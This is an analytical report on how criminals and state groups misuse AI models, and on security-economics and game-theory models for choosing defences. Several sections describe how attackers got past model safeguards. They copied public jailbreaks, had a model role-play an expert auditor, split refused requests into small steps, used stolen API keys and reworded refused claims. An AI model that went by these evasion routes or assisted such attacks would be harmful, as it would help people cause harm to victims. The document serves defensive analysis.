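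The attackers Google has seen include spies from several countries and at least one group of criminals with an unusually advanced attack program. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the program, which could bypass two-factor authentication on a popular system administration tool through a flaw unknown to the tool's makers. Google believes the criminals found the flaw with the help of an AI model, though probably not its own Gemini. They planned to use the program on many targets at once, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first.

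Some attackers want the model itself. Google (2026) reported that private companies around the world frequently try to copy its models, and it calls this a type of corporate espionage. A company that does this may never harm anyone except the provider, so a defence that screens for dangerous subjects would probably miss the copying.

### How skilled they are

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses the largest published sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The paper sorts each account's activity using a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and gives it a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the threat the attacker posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

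Most of these people wanted help with preparation. About 69 percent used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8 percent of the variation. The attacker with the highest possible score, a group that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, no more than dozens of medium-risk accounts did. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help.

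The mix of attackers also changed quickly. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues think better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more people with low or medium skill using Claude during live attacks. A provider that chose its defence using the first half's figures would have been relying on an outdated mix of attackers six months later.

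### How they get past the safeguards

Many attackers don't need to get past a model's safeguards. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that malicious users most commonly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. A scam network probably based in Cambodia used ChatGPT to translate messages and invent senders for them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. A friendly message to a stranger looks harmless, so the scammer has no reason to disguise the request, and training a model against cleverly disguised prompts would do little to stop him.

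Others use jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safeguards. In January 2025, Google reported that attackers tried to get around Gemini's safeguards "in fewer cases", as Fortune (2025) put it. According to Google's report, which Bitdefender quotes, these attempts were crude: attackers copied jailbreaks that anyone could find online and added a short request, such as one for ransomware, which Gemini refused.

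By May 2026, Google was reporting that attackers "often" used the simple trick of inventing a professional reason for a request or telling the model to play an expert. For example, one suspected state group told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while it looked for flaws in router software. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes another approach, in which Russian-speaking malware developers asked ChatGPT for coding help one step at a time after it blocked their direct requests.

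We can't tell from words like "fewer" and "often" what share of attackers use special methods. Guru and colleagues report 84.4 percent for "defense evasion", but that term refers to hiding from the victim's security software, not to trying to trick Claude.

Attackers also have options that a one-prompt game doesn't allow. The French-speaking hacktivist ran his campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI service. His requests blended in with those of the keys' owners, and his software switched between keys automatically. Another operator, producing Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, which a judge scoring only that request would count as a win for the defender, but the operator then attributed the claims to anonymous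 sources instead.

### Who is missing from the reports

The companies can only report on the people they catch, which probably makes attackers look less skilled than they are. Suppose the provider in the earlier example catches 720 of the novices and 33 of the criminals but never notices the state group. If it treats its list of bans as the whole population, it will calculate that X leaves 366 units of harm and Y leaves 585. It will choose X, even if the state group would do 5,000 units of harm and Y is the better choice.

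The companies probably miss capable attackers. Anthropic began investigating the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers who were already following it. Some attackers avoid the companies altogether. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a Chinese-linked group that broke into cloud computers and ran its own AI model there, where no provider could see its requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that others spread their work over several companies' models, so each company may see only part of an operation.

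The choice of which cases to publish has the opposite effect. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. A reader who counted them would conclude that most people who misuse Claude are spies or organised criminals. Guru and colleagues' sample is broader, but it includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, which may over-represent heavy users.

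These two biases don't cancel out in any predictable way. The reports are good evidence that a type of attacker exists and of what it can do, but weak evidence of how common it is. They also give little evidence about h, the harm each attacker would do. Anthropic can see a propagandist write an article, but has to rely on outside sources to learn whether anyone read it. In most of its influence cases, few real people read the content.

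### The case for realistic attackers

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI argue that the many conference papers on red teaming language models, as a whole, don't focus on the right problems, and that researchers should take real attackers more seriously.

They want testers to prioritize checking models against a product's clear safety specifications over abstract ethical principles, and to base attacks on what real attackers might do. They also want testers to examine the whole system, because a company that runs a model can detect and ban malicious users as well as train the model to refuse.

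The example with X and Y gives one reason to agree. A defence can do better against experts and worse against novices, so the ranking depends on which attackers actually use the system, and testers can't just use the strongest attacker they can build. The hacktivist's stolen keys give another reason, because a test in which the attacker can only write prompts can't show whether the company would notice someone using a stolen key.

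Carlini and colleagues' argument for testing against unrealistic attackers still holds when the goal is to find flaws. A team that bases its realistic tests on last year's reports will prepare only for attackers who were caught last year. It therefore makes sense to search for flaws with the strongest attacker available, and to use a realistic mix of attackers to decide which flaws to fix first.

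### What happens when methods spread

A serious objection to planning for different types of attacker is that the differences may not last. A state group may spend months developing a method, but once someone publishes it or puts it into a program, a novice can use it in an afternoon. If everyone soon attacks like an expert, a model with one expert attacker is good after all.

Anthropic's September report contains strong evidence for this. In November 2025, the company described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out attacks with little human involvement. Ten months later, it reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated. The hacktivist's campaign took place in the spring of 2026, about half a year after the first report. Anthropic now thinks the main difference between state groups and small criminal ones is "no longer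 sophistication but intent".

Attackers can get tools and methods from public software, underground markets and each other. Anyone can download software such as PentAGI, which directs AI agents through the steps of an attack, and several of the operations in Anthropic's report used such software. Google has seen attackers use underground markets that sell AI tools for phishing and malware. The criminal group TeamPCP released some of its malware publicly, and Google expects others to imitate its tactics, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). The same group used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass password-theft campaign in less than six hours.

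Some of this may come from better models rather than imitation. As models improve, they do more of the work for everyone, including people who have never heard of the group that Anthropic exposed. Both imitation and better models narrow the gap in ability between attackers.

But attackers can learn to do more harm with the help they get or to get past the provider's safeguards, and these two kinds of learning have opposite effects on the choice between X and Y. In the table below, "more harm" means that each novice would now do 20 units of harm, as much as a criminal. "Better evasion" means that X and Y stop novices and criminals no more often than they stop the state group.

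| What spreads | Harm left under X | Harm left under Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,535 | 1,651 |
| More harm | 2,390 | 8,491 |
| Better evasion | 3,380 | 2,704 |
| Both | 20,480 | 16,384 |

If novices become more dangerous but no better at evasion, X's advantage over Y becomes far larger, because X is the defence that stops novices. Planning only for the state group would then be a much worse mistake for the provider. But Y becomes the better defence once about 15 percent of the novices and criminals can evade the safeguards as well as the state group does.

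There is strong evidence, at least in hacking, that attackers are learning to do more harm, but the evidence that they are getting better at evasion is mixed. In January 2025, the jailbreaks that had spread furthest were the ones that didn't work on Gemini. Providers can read public jailbreaks too and train their models to refuse them, so an attacker with a method that works has a reason to keep it private. Skilled attackers also use simple tricks, as the state group did when it told Gemini to play a security auditor. If state groups and novices tell the same lies, a filter like X may stop more of the state groups than it does in the example.

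However, the lone hacktivist got a month of useful help from Claude, so at least one attacker without an organisation behind him could get past the safeguards on the models he used. The two kinds of learning may also happen together. One of the criminal groups in Anthropic's report used an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its flaws, normally with the owner's permission. Such a program gives anyone who downloads it a more powerful attack, and the requests it sends to the model may resemble those of an honest tester.

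Stronger safeguards might keep evasion from spreading. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and says the safeguards on these models greatly reduce how much they can help an attacker. This supports the idea but doesn't prove it, because Fable had been available for less than three months when the period ended, Mythos was open only to selected organisations, and attackers may have had little reason to switch while the older models still helped them.

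The new way of working also looks less widespread when we count individual attackers instead of classes of attacker. Anthropic found that it had reached every class, but that could be true even if only a few members of each class used it. Few of the 832 banned accounts used Claude to move through a victim's network, although that sample ends in March 2026 and the practice may have grown since. The November 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes attackers as increasingly moving from basic prompts to teams of AI agents that work by themselves.

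Outside hacking, many offenders may have no use for the experts' methods. A romance scammer whose requests already look innocent, for example, gains little from a better jailbreak. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it.

Even if all attackers became equally skilled, their aims would still differ. The ShinyHunters affiliates would still look for companies that might pay a ransom, and the Russian spies would still read Ukrainian officials' messages. A defence that made an attack twice as expensive might persuade the criminals to choose another target but have little effect on the spies. A provider can account for the spread of methods by updating its estimates of each type's skill and choosing defences for the attackers it expects next year, but it would still need to know what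 those attackers want.

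## What an attack costs and when cost deters

Whether a criminal gives up when an attack becomes twice as expensive depends on what the attack earns him and what else he could do with his time. Security economics studies these incentives for both attackers and defenders. According to *Security Economics*, a history of the subject by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, people often date the field to December 2001, when he presented *Why Information Security is Hard*.

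### Who pays when security fails

Anderson compared fraud at cash machines in several countries. In the US, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. Anderson concluded that security tends to fail when the people who could protect a system don't bear the cost of its failure.

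AI misuse may have the same problem. If a fraudster writes his letters with a chatbot, his victims lose their savings and the provider loses at most some of its reputation. A provider that weighs the price of a safeguard against only its own losses will buy too little protection.

Anderson also argued that attackers have statistics on their side. Suppose a program has a million bugs, and each shows up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, tests the program for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, who protects the British Army's computers, gets 10 million hours of testing a year. He finds about 10,000 bugs, but the chance that Paddy's is among them is only 1 percent. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but the hours and failure rate it assumes imply the lower figures, which make the point stronger.)

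Brian does better if one repair can fix many bugs. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives a formula for how much this helps. Suppose 1,000 jailbreaks work on a model and a tester comes across one at random each day. If each repair blocks a single jailbreak, blocking them all takes about 7,500 days on average. If the jailbreaks fall into ten families of 100 and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29 days. Both figures assume that repairs work and that later updates don't undo them, which developers can't take for granted. New abilities, such as reading longer documents, also bring new attacks.

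Paddy's story leaves out whether the bug was worth a year of his evenings. He may think so, but a thief with the same skills might earn more elsewhere.

### How much protection is worth buying

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a firm should spend to protect its information. The firm's expected loss is the chance of an attack, times the chance that the attack succeeds, times the damage. Spending on security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. The firm should keep spending as long as another dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar.

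Suppose the expected loss is $400,000, and spending z dollars divides it by 1 + z/100,000. The first $100,000 halves the expected loss to $200,000. At that point another dollar would save exactly a dollar, so the firm should stop, having spent a quarter of the original expected loss.

For two broad families of such formulas, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend on security is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. In one family, very vulnerable information may not be worth protecting because even a small improvement costs too much. In their example with $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing if an attack's chance of success is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent.

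The 37 percent limit assumes that a firm can buy security in small amounts. If the only useful product costs $390,000 and removes the whole $400,000 loss, the firm should buy it, even though the price exceeds the limit. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, so an AI company can't use their limit to decide how much to spend on preventing biological attacks.

Gordon and Loeb also hold the chance of an attack fixed, so stronger defenses don't make attacks less frequent in their model. The intruder in the free-entry door game likewise attacked however strong the locks were. When the intruder had to pay a fee and could stay home instead, the same locks protected the guard much better, a benefit that Gordon and Loeb's calculation would miss.

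### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most internet users neglect basic precautions, yet most seem to come to no harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) attributes this to the costs of attacking people in large numbers. One of its examples is a thief who could get into some bank accounts if he knew the name of the owner's dog.

Suppose it costs $1 to find out each person's dog's name, and one name in 10,000 unlocks an account worth $1,000. A thief who tries a million people spends $1 million and steals $100,000. Attacking only the hundred careless people would be profitable, but they are safe because he can't tell them apart from the others beforehand.

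Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* generalizes this for attackers who want money. Their average gain, counting failed attempts, must exceed their average cost, which includes finding victims and turning access into cash. Cashing out is often the hard part because banks can reverse most transfers. A thief with a stolen password therefore needs a "money mule", who receives the reversible transfer and sends on an irreversible one, and mules are scarcer than stolen passwords.

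This condition doesn't restrain an attacker whose attempts are free or whose prize is infinitely valuable. Such an attacker would try every method on every target, much like the attacker in zero-sum self-play. Herley doubts that any real attack is completely free. If sending spam cost nothing, it would crowd out all other internet traffic.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, applies the same reasoning to the well-known puzzle of why these scammers don't claim to be from a less suspicious country, such as Switzerland. In one online collection of emails promising a share of a secret fortune, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 percent mentioned other West African countries, even though many people associate such stories with fraud.

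Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but the scammer then has to write back, often many times, to everyone who answers. He wastes his time on anyone who becomes suspicious before paying. A more believable story would bring in more victims, but also many more people who never pay. The absurd story puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, who are the people he wants to hear from.

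If an attacker spends k following up each reply and makes a net gain of g from each victim, answering everyone is profitable only if the share of victims among those who reply exceeds k/(g + k). With k = $20 and g = $2,000, that threshold is just under 1 percent.

Herley suggests using this against scammers by adding fake victims. If 1,000 people reply and 20 of them would pay, the scammer makes $40,000 from those 20 and loses $19,600 on the other 980, for a profit of $20,400. At the same loss per reply, just over 1,000 fake replies would eliminate that profit.

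When potential victims become rarer, a scammer who can tell good prospects from bad may contact fewer people, which protects potential victims too. In one of Herley's examples, when the share of potential victims in the population falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the number of people the scammer successfully attacks falls by a factor of about 24, because he now has to ignore most of the potential victims who remain.

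### Attackers who reuse old methods

An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) describes attackers who avoid writing new exploits because each one costs a lot to develop and very little to keep using. In the model, an old exploit works on fewer computers as owners fix the flaw, and the attacker develops another only when the extra income will justify the development cost.

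An attacker who can already exploit one flaw in a version of a program can reach few additional computers by exploiting a second flaw in the same version. Allodi and colleagues therefore predict that mass attackers will usually ignore the second flaw.

They tested their predictions on two million attack signatures (records of detected attacks) that the security company Symantec collected from more than a million computers. For about 800 days after an attack on one flaw, another attack on the same flaw remained more likely than an attack on a new one. An earlier study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that a typical exploit lasted about two years and that one flaw accounted for most attacks on each software version.

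The pattern was less clear for servers, where attackers may need several exploits to get past extra defences. The model describes mass attackers, and a spy with one valuable target has more reason to develop a new attack. But the attackers who copied public jailbreaks and tried them on Gemini behaved much as the model predicts. Many real attackers reuse what worked last time, so they are less inventive than the attacker a defender trains against in self-play.

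The all-powerful attacker of traditional security advice appears in this theory as a special case, in which a new exploit costs nothing.

### A race to find the weakness

In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the defender's spending can change the attacker's decision. An AI system has a weakness, which could be a jailbreak or an opening for prompt injection. The defender first decides how much to invest in finding weaknesses and in repairing the damage after an attack. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search for a weakness. The outcome depends on five quantities, with time measured here in days.

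| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | Rate at which the defender finds and removes the weakness before an attack |
| μ | Rate at which the defender repairs the system after a successful attack |
| v | Attacker's gain for each day the attack keeps working |
| r | Search productivity: how much one unit of effort adds to the attacker's rate of discovery |
| c | Cost of one unit of effort |

An attacker who commits a units of effort finds the weakness at rate ra. Both sides' search times are random, and the attacker gets there first with probability ra/(ra + m). The attack then works for 1/μ days on average, so the prize for winning the race is v/μ. His expected profit is

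(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

The first small amount of effort is the most productive. It raises his chance of winning by about r/m per unit, which is worth vr/(mμ). If that is no more than c, he shouldn't start. He is therefore deterred when

mμ ≥ vr/c.

If mμ is smaller, the attacker adds effort until another unit would cost as much as it brings in. The chance of a compromise is then 1 − √(mμc/(vr)).

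Suppose v = 100, r = 0.02 and c = 1, so vr/c = 2. The defender finds weaknesses at rate m = 0.5 per day, or one every two days on average.

| Repair rate μ | Average length of a compromise | Attacker's effort | Chance of compromise | Attacker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 2 | 12 hours | 10.4 | 29% | 4.3 |
| 4 | 6 hours | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Faster repairs make an attack less likely to succeed, even though they begin only after it has succeeded. The attacker expects to gain less from success, so he puts less effort into the search. At a repair rate of μ = 4, he could expect only six hours of use, which is too little to make the search worth starting.

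Better discovery can also make the attacker try harder but succeed less often. With μ = 1 and m = 0.1, he puts in 17 units of effort and succeeds 78 percent of the time. When m rises to 0.5, he puts in 25 units to keep up but succeeds only half the time. A provider that sees people trying harder to break its model therefore shouldn't conclude that its defences are getting worse.

### What free attacks imply

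The next table uses the same formula with cheaper effort. The defender still has m = 0.5.

| Cost per unit of effort, c | Chance of compromise, μ = 1 | Chance of compromise, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 99.5% | 99% |

As c falls to zero, compromise becomes certain at any fixed rates of discovery and repair, because the attacker can search enough to always win the race. A zero-sum game with free attacks builds in this result, which is one reason it can make deployed systems look hopeless unless they have no weaknesses.

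Wrongly assuming that attacks are free also distorts the choice between defences. When attacks are free, finding weaknesses a little faster achieves nothing in this model, because the attacker still finds them first. Faster repair still helps, since raising μ from 1 to 4 cuts the average compromise from a day to six hours. A defender who made this mistake would therefore undervalue the search for weaknesses.

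### Stopping short of deterrence

Even when a defender can deter an attacker, doing so may cost too much. Suppose each day of compromise costs the defender 100. Raising the discovery rate m by 1 costs 40, and raising the repair rate μ by 1 costs 10. The defender starts with m = 0.5 and μ = 1 and faces the attacker from the example above.

| Plan | m | μ | Chance of compromise | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total |
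|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Cheapest deterrence | 0.71 | 2.83 | 0% | 26.57 | 0 | 26.57 |
| Lowest total cost | 0.5 | 2.46 | 22% | 14.65 | 8.72 | 23.37 |

Deterrence is much better than doing nothing, but the best plan is to let the attacker keep trying and sometimes succeed. Compromises are then fairly rare and last less than half a day, so removing the remaining risk isn't worth it.

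With these numbers, deterrence is the best plan if a unit of discovery costs 25 or less, or a unit of repair costs about 3 or less. The limit for discovery is half the defender's daily loss divided by vr/c. It rises with the damage and the cost of attacking, and falls as the attacker becomes more productive or has more to gain.

The calculation also depends on whose losses count, as in Anderson's comparison of banks. Suppose repair is fixed at μ = 1 and a unit of discovery costs 20. Deterring the attacker costs 30 and prevents an expected loss of 50. But if the provider bears only 40 percent of the damage and its users and the public bear the rest, its own expected loss is 20, so it does best to buy no extra discovery, and the attacker continues attacking.

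In one set of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, the defender's best plan changes as the cost of attack effort falls. When a unit of effort costs 0.6, the defender should deter the attacker. At 0.25, it should invest in both discovery and repair but accept a 58 percent chance of compromise. At 0.125, it should spend only on repair, which brings its total cost to 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender who could improve only discovery.

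They also found that cheaper repair can reduce harm without making attacks any rarer. As long as investing in both discovery and repair is worthwhile, the defender responds to cheaper repair by buying more of it and less discovery. The chance of compromise stays the same, but each compromise is shorter. A provider that counted only successful attacks would miss this improvement.

All these numbers are illustrative. Majumdar and Chavan did not fit their model to data on real attacks, and nobody can easily look up the value of r for a criminal group.

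### Cheaper scams and cheaper exploits

Older evidence suggests that cybercrime earned less than its reputation implies. According to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Fake antivirus software brought in an estimated $97 million worldwide, and scam messages from supposedly stranded travellers brought in $10 million. A thousand compromised computers in rich countries sold for roughly $100 to $180. With returns this low, small changes in cost could decide whether an attack was worthwhile.

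AI can reduce the cost of the slow, personal parts of a scam. Suppose a chatbot can handle the correspondence for 20 cents per reply instead of $20. The scammer in the earlier example would then need about one victim in every 10,000 replies to break even, instead of almost one in 100. He could afford to correspond with people who will never pay, so he would no longer have much reason to mention Nigeria, and a believable email would become the better choice. It would also take almost 200,000 fake victims to wipe out his profit, up from about 1,000.

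AI may also reduce the protection people get from being one of many. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. A targeted attacker must look for unusually valuable victims to make up for that effort. If an AI agent could learn each dog's name for 5 cents, the thief who spent $1 million to steal $100,000 would spend only $50,000 and profit from attacking ordinary people.

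But AI doesn't lower every cost equally. Suppose a scammer spends $5 on writing a letter and $15 on recruiting money mules and moving the money. If AI writes the letter for free, the total cost falls by only a quarter. In that case, a bank that makes it harder to move stolen money may do more to deter the fraud than a chatbot that refuses to write the letter.

Allodi and colleagues' theory predicts that attackers will switch to new flaws sooner if exploits cost less to develop. Their data end long before language models could write useful attack code, so the 800-day figure is probably out of date. The speed of TeamPCP's password-theft campaign and the large share of banned Claude accounts used to develop malware suggest that AI saves attackers the labour that the work-averse attacker most wants to avoid, though neither shows how much money the attacks made.

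Safeguards raise the attacker's costs. Suppose a new filter makes finding a jailbreak take ten times as many hours of expert work. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, r then falls to a tenth of its old value, and the defender in the example deters the attacker even at μ = 1. If the attacker can hand the search to an AI that works for a tenth of the price, c also falls to a tenth, which cancels the filter's effect.

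The defender can use AI too. The chance of compromise depends only on the ratio of mμ to vr/c, so it stays the same if AI makes both sides' searches ten times as fast. Repair may be harder to speed up than search. An automated tester might find a jailbreak in minutes, but the company still has to change the model or its filters and check that the change doesn't block ordinary requests or reopen an old weakness.

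### Attackers whom cost does not stop

Herley limits his argument to attackers who want money. Those with other motives can skip cashing out, which is difficult. His example is the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his accounts and then wiped several of his devices. A thief would have found little to sell, but the attack was enough for someone who wanted to cause trouble or attract attention.

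Suppose a state group values a day of access at 10,000 instead of 100. With m = 0.5 and μ = 4, which deterred the criminal, the group succeeds 90 percent of the time. To deter it, the defender would have to make mμ a hundred times as large. For such attackers, the worst-case assumption behind the zero-sum model is much closer to the truth.

Higher costs can still make an attacker who won't give up less likely to succeed, because even intelligence services have limited budgets. If the group can spend only 100 on the search, its chance of success falls from 90 to 80 percent. If the defender then doubles the cost of each unit of effort, the same budget buys half as much searching and the chance falls to 67 percent.

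Deterrence can also fail because an attacker overestimates his return. Herley describes one who thinks potential victims are ten times as common as they are, expects five times the true gain relative to his costs, and overrates his ability to spot good targets. As a result, he expects almost 7,000 times the return he will get. Someone like this may attack at a loss until his money runs out, and his mistake doesn't make his victims any better off.

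Attackers can share costs, too. Allodi and colleagues point out that mass attackers often buy or rent exploits instead of writing them. If someone who finds a jailbreak can sell it to 50 criminals who would each pay 100 a day, then v is 5,000. At m = 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance of compromise is 86 percent, even though none of the buyers would have searched for the jailbreak alone. To deter the seller, the defender has to consider the value of the whole market. But a single repair can take the jailbreak away from every buyer at once.

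### Moving to open-weight models

A criminal who stops attacking one company's model may still get help elsewhere, for example from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. People can run such a model on their own computers, where its developer can't see their requests or close their accounts.

Suppose the attacker in the example could earn 10 by using an open-weight model. He will leave the company's model once he expects to earn less than that from it, which happens when μ reaches about 1.5. Without the alternative, he would have stayed until μ reached 4. This makes him easier to deter, but deterring him prevents less harm. Just before he leaves, his attacks cause an expected loss of about 26. If he then causes a loss of 20 with the open-weight model, the company will record a reduction of about 26, but the total loss will have fallen by only about 6.

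The developer of an open-weight model can't deter the attacker in the same way. Once someone finds a way past the safeguards, the developer can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. For those copies μ is zero, so no rate of discovery can make mμ large enough. Users can also remove the safeguards themselves, as someone had done with one of the Llama models that Liu and colleagues tested.

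Some attackers have already done this, including the Chinese-linked group that ran its own model on hijacked cloud computers. Others may not need a jailbreak, since some open-weight models refused almost none of the harmful biology requests in RefusalBench.

The effect of deterrence then depends on how much worse the attacker's alternative is. A romance scammer needs fluent, friendly messages, and a free model that is a year or two old may write them well enough. Driving him away from the best models will protect few people. A group searching network equipment for unknown flaws has more to lose by switching to a weaker model, and it has to pay for the computers that run the model. If the weaker model finds too few flaws to cover those costs, the group may give up the search.

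## Stackelberg security games compared with self-play

A criminal who leaves a well-defended model for a less well-defended one is choosing between targets. Stackelberg security games, which are used to plan patrols at airports and ports, model that choice. The defender moves first, as in Majumdar and Chavan's game, but here she decides where to put a fixed number of guards. The attacker also has his own payoffs, whereas in zero-sum self-play his payoff is simply the negative of the defender's.

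### Targets, coverage and commitment

A security game has a list of targets, a defender with fewer guards than targets, and an attacker who strikes one target. A target's coverage is the probability that it is guarded when the attacker strikes. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if the attacker strikes it while it is guarded and one for each player if he strikes it while it is unguarded. The theory requires only that a guard makes the attack better for the defender and worse for the attacker.

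The players' payoffs need not sum to zero. For example, a terrorist may care about the cost of mounting an attack or its propaganda value, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* points out that neither may matter much to the defender.

The defender commits to her coverage first. The attacker learns it, perhaps by watching for a few weeks, but he can't tell where the guards will be on a particular day. He then strikes the target with the highest expected payoff for him.

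In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the usual solution of these games, an attacker who finds two targets equally good chooses the one the defender prefers. The defender can usually get almost the same result without this assumption by shifting her coverage slightly, so that the attacker strictly prefers that target.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose a company has one guard for a laboratory and a jewellery shop. A break-in at the laboratory would do more damage, but a thief would find more to sell at the shop. If the thief goes to the building with the guard, neither he nor the company gains or loses anything.

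| Target | Company's payoff if unguarded | Thief's payoff if unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | −10 | +2 |
| Shop | −4 | +6 |

First suppose the company treats the game as zero-sum and assumes the attacker wants whatever hurts the company most. If the guard is at the laboratory with probability c, the expected loss is 10(1 − c) from an attack there and 4c from an attack on the shop. The company minimizes the larger of these losses by making them equal, at c = 10/14, or about 0.71. Its expected loss is then about 2.86 whichever target the attacker picks, so it can't be higher than that whatever he wants.

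Now suppose the company uses the thief's true payoffs. He expects 2(1 − c) from the laboratory and 6c from the shop, which are equal at c = 0.25. If he breaks the tie in the company's favour, he goes to the shop, where the guard is present three-quarters of the time, and the company loses only 1.0. To avoid relying on how he breaks the tie, the company can set c to 0.26. The thief then expects 1.56 from the shop and 1.48 from the laboratory, and the company loses 1.04.

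This plan leaves the laboratory unguarded most nights because a thief has little use for it. An arsonist who wants to cause as much damage as possible would go straight there.

| Plan | Guard's time at laboratory / shop | Loss to a thief | Loss to an arsonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that the attacker wants the company's loss | 0.71 / 0.29 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Use the thief's true payoffs | 0.25 / 0.75 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

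Knowing what the attacker wants saves the company 1.86 if it is right and costs it 4.64 if it is wrong.

### Two ways to make the game zero-sum

A zero-sum model can also give the company the second plan. The difference lies in whose payoffs the modeller keeps.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proves that when the attacker strikes one target, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the highest payoff the attacker can get. They are also her equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game where the attacker keeps his true payoffs and she receives the negative of each. In the example, her strategy in that game is 0.25/0.75. Zero-sum self-play instead keeps the defender's score and gives the attacker its negative, which leads her to play 0.71/0.29.

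The proof turns an equilibrium of the true game into one of the zero-sum game:

1. If the attacker strikes a target with probability a, and a guard there reduces the defender's loss by D, then each extra unit of coverage is worth aD to her.
2. In the zero-sum game, she instead counts what the guard takes from the attacker, A, so the same coverage is worth aA.
3. Multiply each attack probability by D/A, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The values of coverage in the zero-sum game are now proportional to those in the true game, so her best coverage is the same.
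4. The attacker's payoffs haven't changed and he strikes the same set of targets, so he is still playing a best reply.
5. The same steps work in reverse. The defender therefore has the same equilibrium strategies in both games, and in a zero-sum game those are her minimax strategies.

In the true game, if the company and the thief choose at the same time, the thief goes to the laboratory with probability 4/14 and the shop with probability 10/14. Step 3 changes these probabilities to 3/4 and 1/4, his equilibrium strategy in the zero-sum game.

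The second zero-sum game gives the right plan but predicts the wrong loss: 1.5, which is the thief's expected gain. If the company and the thief choose at the same time, the company loses 2.86, no less than under the first plan. The thief can't go to the shop every time, because the company would then guard it every time, so he sometimes goes to the laboratory. The loss falls to 1.0 only if the company commits to its coverage and the thief sees it and goes to the shop.

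Negating the attacker's payoffs is therefore harmless if the modeller only wants a plan, but the modeller has to know those payoffs. A developer who uses self-play can get the defender's score from a judge model without knowing anything about real attackers. This is a practical advantage, but the resulting defence can't make use of real attackers' indifference to some targets.

### When the attacker may not be watching

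Some guards are hard to observe. Air marshals, for instance, travel undercover, so a hijacker may have to choose a flight without knowing how often marshals are aboard. The defender then seems to face a choice between her Stackelberg strategy and a Nash strategy. Zhengyu Yin, Dmytro Korzhyk and colleagues addressed this problem in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, a 2010 conference paper that they later expanded with more experiments.

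They first proved that Nash equilibria in security games are interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker. Most games lack this property. For example, it is an equilibrium for two drivers to both keep left or both keep right, but they aren't safe if one keeps left and the other keeps right. In a security game, the defender doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind, though her payoff can still depend on which one he follows.

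They also proved that every Stackelberg strategy is a Nash strategy if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Airport checkpoints meet this condition because each covers a single road. The police can then use the Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether anyone is watching.

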